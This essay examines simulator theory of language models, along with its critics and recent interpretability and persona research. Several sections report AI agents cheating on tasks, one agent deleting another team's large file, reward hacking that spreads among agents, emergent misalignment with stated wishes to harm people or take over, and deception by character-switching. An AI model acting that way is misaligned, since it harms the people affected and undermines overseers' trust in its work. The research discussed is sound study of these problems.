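cfoster0's complaint about "strained analogy-making" is most justified when applied to the description of GPT as a weighted mixture of text sources. cfoster0 had the same impression of many other posts on simulator theory. The best reply would have been Nardo's solution to the decomposition problem, which veered was looking forward to. Without it, words like "amplitude" and "superposition" add little to a standard Bayesian average. The complaint about restating existing work is also partly justified here, because in 2021 Xie and colleagues had already described learning from a prompt as Bayesian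 inference over hidden sources.

The analogy at least suggests some research. In Remark 12, Nardo proposes a "simulacra ecology", which would study how simulacra interact without going back to the network each time, much as ecologists study tigers without quantum theory. In Remark 13, Nardo points out that a network with random weights wouldn't simulate anything, so a full theory must explain why training on text produces a simulator.

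Nardo accepts that nobody can derive simulacra formally from page probabilities, because nobody has a prior definition of a simulacrum. Nardo's only check is whether predictions about simulacra agree with predictions about pages. But the rival mixtures all predict the same text, so this check can't distinguish between them, though evidence from inside the network might.

### Looking inside the network

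Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small networks on text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple machine that moves at random between hidden states and prints tokens as it goes. A reader who knows how the machine works but can't see its state can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state from the tokens. These probabilities are the reader's belief state.

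One of the machines had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle. The points a perfect reader could reach formed a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal values to the correct belief states, and the same fractal appeared. The pattern emerged gradually during training and vanished when they shuffled the belief states among the texts.

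Another machine printed two random bits, then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. Here, different belief states often give the same probabilities for the next token but not for later ones. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). So the network represented more about the source than it needed to predict the next token.

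This bears on the decomposition problem because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same text. Shai and colleagues argue that one description is nevertheless canonical, the one that treats two pasts as different only if they lead to different predictions about the future. They expect networks to learn the smallest model that fits this description, which would be the kind of objective answer Nardo wanted. But the hidden Markov models they studied had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and they note that a description of natural language would be too large for a network to hold without compression.

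*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary open language models instead of toy networks. The language models read sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. After they had read enough letters to predict well, a linear map recovered the correct belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Altering the internal values to match a different belief shifted the predictions to fit it, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

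Balcells and colleagues distinguish identifying which process is producing the text from inferring what state that process is in. Nardo's weights concern the first task. The experiment mostly measured the second, since it read the beliefs only after the model had settled on a process. The results show that models can track a hidden state roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but not that they keep a list of premises with a weight for each. The map may also have picked up some other feature from which the beliefs can be recovered.

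*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking documents while a program nudged it with one of eight hidden influences, arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the program moved to a neighbouring influence. A small model trained on these documents could identify the current influence 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer. The fit to the ideal observer's beliefs was only moderate (R² = 0.49), and a model trained on text where the influence could jump anywhere did almost as well (0.41). The small model's success therefore came mostly from recognising the influences and little from knowing the order in which they changed.

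*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) may help answer veered's question of how to divide a premise into simulacra. By Jerpelea's account, it found that networks trained on several hidden processes at once keep a separate belief about each process in nearly independent parts of their internal space. If networks did the same for Caesar and Cicero, that would be an objective reason to count them as two simulacra. So far the evidence comes from artificial text.

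### Are simulacra real?

In Remark 17 of *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo defends "simulacra realism", the view that simulacra are real in the same sense as macroscopic physical objects. The argument has three premises, in the ordinary logical sense of the word:

1. A macroscopic object is a pattern, and a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful, above all for explaining and predicting. Nardo calls this Dennett's criterion, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett.
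2. This criterion is what justifies believing in tigers and chairs.
3. Theories that include simulacra are useful in the same way, provided that trained models have the right structure.

One objection to the criterion is that a theory can be useful even if its objects don't exist. Knowing Hamlet's character helps an audience predict what the actor will do next, but nobody concludes that Denmark has such a prince. Nardo replies that fundamental physics looks nothing like everyday life, so people need some criterion of this kind to conclude that chairs and tigers exist, and any criterion that admits those will also admit simulacra. But a criterion that also required objects to have a location and a mass would admit chairs and exclude Caesar's simulacrum.

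Someone who finds the criterion plausible can still doubt the second premise. People believed in tigers because they encountered them, long before they had theories about them. On this view, a successful theory of tigers is evidence that tigers exist, but their existence doesn't consist in the theory's success. Useful theories of simulacra would then need further support to show that simulacra exist.

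Nardo concedes that whether the third premise is true is an open technical question. The answer depends on the decomposition problem, because if the division into simulacra is arbitrary, their usefulness may reflect the interests of the people studying the model. Simulacra are also less definite than physical objects. A real cloak has a colour whether or not anyone mentions it, but if the page never mentions the colour of Caesar's cloak, one continuation may make it red and another white.

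Murray Shanahan, a researcher in AI and cognition, instead describes a chatbot as playing a role. People can then say that the character wants or believes something, as they do with Hamlet, without claiming that anything has those wants or beliefs. They can still use talk about characters to predict what the chatbot will do, without accepting Nardo's conclusion.

The two readings may be closer than they look. Nardo quotes the philosopher of physics David Wallace's criterion that "a tiger is any pattern which behaves like a tiger". A tiger in a generated story can eat only other characters, so by that criterion it is at most a tiger-like pattern in text. Shanahan could accept that such a pattern exists. Nardo attributes the view to being less realist about physical objects rather than more realist about simulacra.

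## Using the simulator picture to predict behaviour

Whether or not simulacra are real, most people who adopt the simulator view want to use it to predict what a model will write after a given prompt. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* contains four working rules for this, spread over several remarks. Nardo wrote them for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and newer models are a harder test of them.

### Ask what an ideal predictor would print

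Nardo admits to using an imaginary model, LLM-∞, as a first approximation to real ones. It has the same training text and context window as a real model but learns from that text as well as possible.

Remark 14 builds a next-token predictor from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction from the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could have printed the data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so that simple explanations count most. To score a candidate for the next token, Nardo appends the prompt and the candidate to the entire training text. Nardo then cuts the result into samples, one per token, each containing that token and as many of the tokens before it as fit in the context window, and joins the samples in random order into one long string. The candidate's score is the probability Solomonoff's method gives this string, averaged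 over all possible orders. Rescaling the candidates' scores so that they sum to 1 gives the prediction. No computer could run this procedure, because it would have to know what every possible program eventually prints.

As veered pointed out in the comments, LLM-∞ is optimal only for a particular training text. This makes it useful because it directs attention to what the text contains. Beth Barnes, who works on AI safety, gives a good example in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*. A model was given a prompt that introduced a blog post but included only its title, "The Future Of NLP", and was asked what the post says about the history of the field. It replied that the post describes decades of rapid progress. Barnes suspects that this happens partly because the training data includes documents with missing text, such as words inside an image. One reader admitted that they would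 have made something up too.

*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* describes a similar case, in which a model wrote reviews of invented films in the voices of famously truthful characters. An honest person would say they had never heard of the film, but the text under a review heading is nearly always a review.

LLM-∞ is a poor guide when the answer is hard to compute. With unlimited computing power, it could solve Yudkowsky's hash puzzle by trying every possible text.

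### Ask people who know the subject

Nardo suggests asking historians of the late Roman Republic to predict a simulated dialogue between Caesar and Cicero. Remark 18 extends this advice to every field. Nardo calls language models "a low-dimensional microcosm of reality", and concludes that anyone who trusts ecologists about tigers should also trust them about simulated tigers. It doesn't follow that people should listen to every academic who has an opinion on GPT-4.

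Expert knowledge of the world can lead to wrong predictions about a base model, because the model learns from text about the world. Historians doubt that Caesar's last words were "Et tu, Brute?", which is Shakespeare's line, but most people repeat that version. A historian who relied on the ancient evidence could easily predict the wrong words. Barnes makes the same point about an experiment too expensive for anyone to have run. The model may predict the result someone would have made up, so a physicist who correctly worked out the real result could still be wrong about the model's output.

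### Judge the model together with its prompt

In Remark 15, Nardo says that whether GPT-5, then a future model, is capable, aligned or safe depends on the prompt, just as whether an Apple Mac is capable of drug discovery depends on what is in its memory.

Remark 11 formally defines an engineering task as a condition on how Dynamic GPT behaves in the long run, such as a 99 per cent chance of never reaching an abusive page. A solution is a starting page, or a probability distribution over starting pages, that meets the condition. Nardo calls these definitions a first draft. They leave out post-training, which changes the network instead of the prompt.

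That turns out to be a large omission. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a company that tests AI systems launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The figures are averages over the same 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example: an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Some of the results were:

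| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, had a range of 1.2 to 7.8), but they are far too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Two Macs running the same program give the same result, whereas here the same scenarios produced a nearly eightyfold difference between models.

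The situation also strongly affects behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, using 20,111 agents. Vaid told agents that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when agents had no earlier work by teammates to look at, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent did. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work, where 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of the others. Anyone reporting a safety score therefore needs to specify both the model and the situation.

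Nardo's comparison with a computer is better at explaining prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in a document that an agent is supposed to treat as data. Ordinary computers keep data and instructions in the same memory, with no physical difference between them, and Nardo observes that the same is true of a prompt. Resistance to these attacks also varies by model. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models, which had middling scores for cheating, were among the most resistant.

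### Build characters that can be reused

In Remark 16, Nardo expects prompting to develop as programming did. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out a processor's operations one at a time. Once memory was large enough to hold a compiler, a program that translates from a more convenient language, they could write a word such as "sort" and leave the details to the machine.

The remark sketches an imaginary prompting language called EigenFlux. It begins with a novel-length text that introduces characters called Alice1, Alice2 and so on, who might include a ruthless bond trader and a humble scientist. A user then writes a story in which these characters work on the user's data. The user has to know what each Alice does, but not how the opening text produces that behaviour.

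Nardo intended the method to improve safety. Engineers would test each character by trying to make it misbehave, combine the characters that passed, test the combination, and then use it as a single part of a larger system. Nardo suspected that this method, along with other tools, could produce an AI safe and capable enough to automate alignment research.

One commenter objected that every new model would need its own opening text, much as each type of processor needs its own compiler, and that random sampling would make the results unreliable. Another had tried something similar with GPT-4, giving it a description of a type of character from a fictional world, excerpts from the fiction, and a story in which the character dies in a plane crash and wakes up in a chatroom. GPT-4 wrote mediocre fan fiction and soon returned to its usual assistant's voice.

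Vaid's experiments point to a deeper problem. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, whereas "sort" does the same thing whatever else the program contains. Nardo's plan does include tests of combinations, but even ten characters form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

### Does the word "simulator" help?

Anyone could follow these rules without calling GPT a simulator. Barnes doubted that the word adds much to saying that a model predicts what would come next in its training data, and thought it led people into several mistakes. Barnes called the post making these criticisms rough and possibly uncharitable.

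Barnes had met people who thought a perfect predictor could replace hacking if they prompted it with a terminal on the target's computer and read the secrets in its output. But the training text doesn't contain that computer's files, so it doesn't determine the correct continuation. Barnes also expected AI to have transformed the world in other ways long before a model could do this, and raised the same objection to treating current models as simulations of physics.

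Another mistake is to trust long runs, because errors build up until the text no longer resembles anything in training. A capable model may also detect that the text is machine-written and start to imitate older models. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt also warns that good predictors can be bad generators, as in the hash example.

Training encourages the network to compute things early that will help with later tokens, though Barnes had once assumed that all its work at each position serves the next token. A commenter called porby replied, much as janus had argued, that encouraging the network to compute things early does not encourage it to steer the text towards easier tokens.

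Finally, Barnes questioned whether very capable models would stay distinct from the agents they simulate. A model might predict some text better by treating it as the output of a language model and simulating that model's reasoning. The simulated agent could then become part of how the real model works. Barnes considered this speculative.

One commenter on Barnes's post defended the framing as a way to correct two worse confusions, treating base models as agents with goals and dismissing them as "stochastic parrots" that string words together without understanding. The framing also reminds people that the training text has many authors, so they should expect different behaviour when a prompt suggests a different author.

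A commenter on "Simulators" argued more modestly that the framing is no more accurate than thinking about next-token prediction, but sometimes puts the relevant ideas in a more convenient form, which helps people invent prompts. The framing also suits some systems better than others. GPT can continue a text in the style of whoever began it, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can't take the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue in Carlsen's style.

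This version is the easiest to defend. It implies that we should rely on next-token prediction whenever it disagrees with the simulator picture, as it does over the invented films. A vivid word like "simulator" can make people think they understand more than they do. According to *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*, a critic named Turner said that talk of simulation often gives "a false sense of understanding".

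### Bad code and bad characters

Thinking about characters does seem to help with an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned chatbots, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant answered simple programming requests with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or insecure code with an educational purpose.

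Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain the result in *The Persona Selection Model* by asking what sort of character would give such answers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model gives 99 per cent weight to a helpful assistant, who leaves a flaw in one answer in a hundred, and 1 per cent to a malicious one, who leaves one in half of its answers. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the malicious character's weight to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user asks for the flaw, both characters supply it and the weights stay the same.

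Developers have used this as a remedy by adding a request for insecure code to the training prompts. The model then learns to write the code without becoming broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They also mention a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

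There is also evidence from inside the network. Marks and colleagues report that Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, which they called the "toxic persona" feature. The bad behaviour increased when the feature was strengthened and decreased when it was suppressed. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

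Anyone who knows the result can easily think of a character that fits it, so the story alone is weak evidence. The controls and the internal feature are stronger evidence because those findings could have come out differently. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of safety training, but erosion alone doesn't explain why an educational purpose should prevent it.

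### The persona selection model

According to Marks and colleagues, predictive training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, we can predict what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant would do. They credit the idea to janus and several others.

Chatbots sometimes talk as though they were human characters. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Lu and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, found a direction in models' internal space that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, with helpful professionals near the Assistant's end. If that is right, post-training has already moved a chatbot most of the way towards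 a clever expert, so telling it to play one should help less than it helped GPT-3.

Marks and colleagues also report some of the best evidence against a purely predictive account. They wrote a user's message that would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question about dice if a coin landed heads, and ask it for a program to poison a city's water if the coin landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The same bias appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. LLM-∞ would presumably have done the same as the base model, so it predicts Claude's behaviour poorly here. One possible explanation is that the Assistant's preferences influence text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

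Knowing the Assistant's character might also not be enough to predict the system's behaviour. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar. It could also learn to switch characters whenever the subject comes up, from one who knows about events up to 2025 to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, neither character lies, but the system still deceives the user.

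The theory's main weakness is its flexibility. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that the sum was correct, said it was incorrect, and then apologised. Few human characters would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant but had conflicting ideas about the character. If strange behaviour can always be explained as a failed attempt to portray a character, very little evidence can count against the theory, and they accept that it needs to be stated more precisely.

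### What rewards change

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce high-scoring text, which may be text that the training data makes unlikely. For the phrase that continues with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent, suppose the scoring gives "coffee" one extra point. If nothing keeps the model close to its original probabilities, training on these scores should make it always write "coffee".

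Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution then multiplies each original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales. "Coffee" rises to 54 per cent if β is 1, and to 98 per cent if β is 0.2. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of evidence, so a defender of the simulator view can describe the result as a simulator with new weights. But as the penalty weakens, the training text becomes a worse guide to what the model will write.

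Later training may explain why some agents cheat. Programmers seldom write about rigging their own tests, but a model rewarded for passing tests can earn that reward by rigging them. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so the huge differences in Gray Swan's results probably come mostly from later training.

Marks and colleagues answer that adapting an existing character is usually an easier way to earn rewards than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also note that even heavily trained models write like base models outside the chat format. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and filled in the rest.

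They cite conflicting evidence on how much post-training adds. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar kinds of encryption, while in another, small models seemed to acquire new chess abilities. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could create goals that belong to no character. Post-training grew a great deal during 2025, and their impression was that the theory still predicted behaviour no less accurately than before, but they had not measured this.

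A commenter on the forum version of *the persona selection model* raised a different possibility, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*, that reinforcement learning might keep the Assistant but gradually distort it. For instance, the model would still describe itself as honest, but "honest" would have come to allow any convenient turn of phrase. Someone who relied on the ordinary meaning of the word would predict the model's behaviour wrongly.

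The idea of characters may still help to predict how rewarding one behaviour affects others. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 on models that had learned to cheat during training and then went on to more serious misbehaviour. The persona selection model would predict this, since rewarding an assistant for cheating is evidence that it is the kind of character who cheats.
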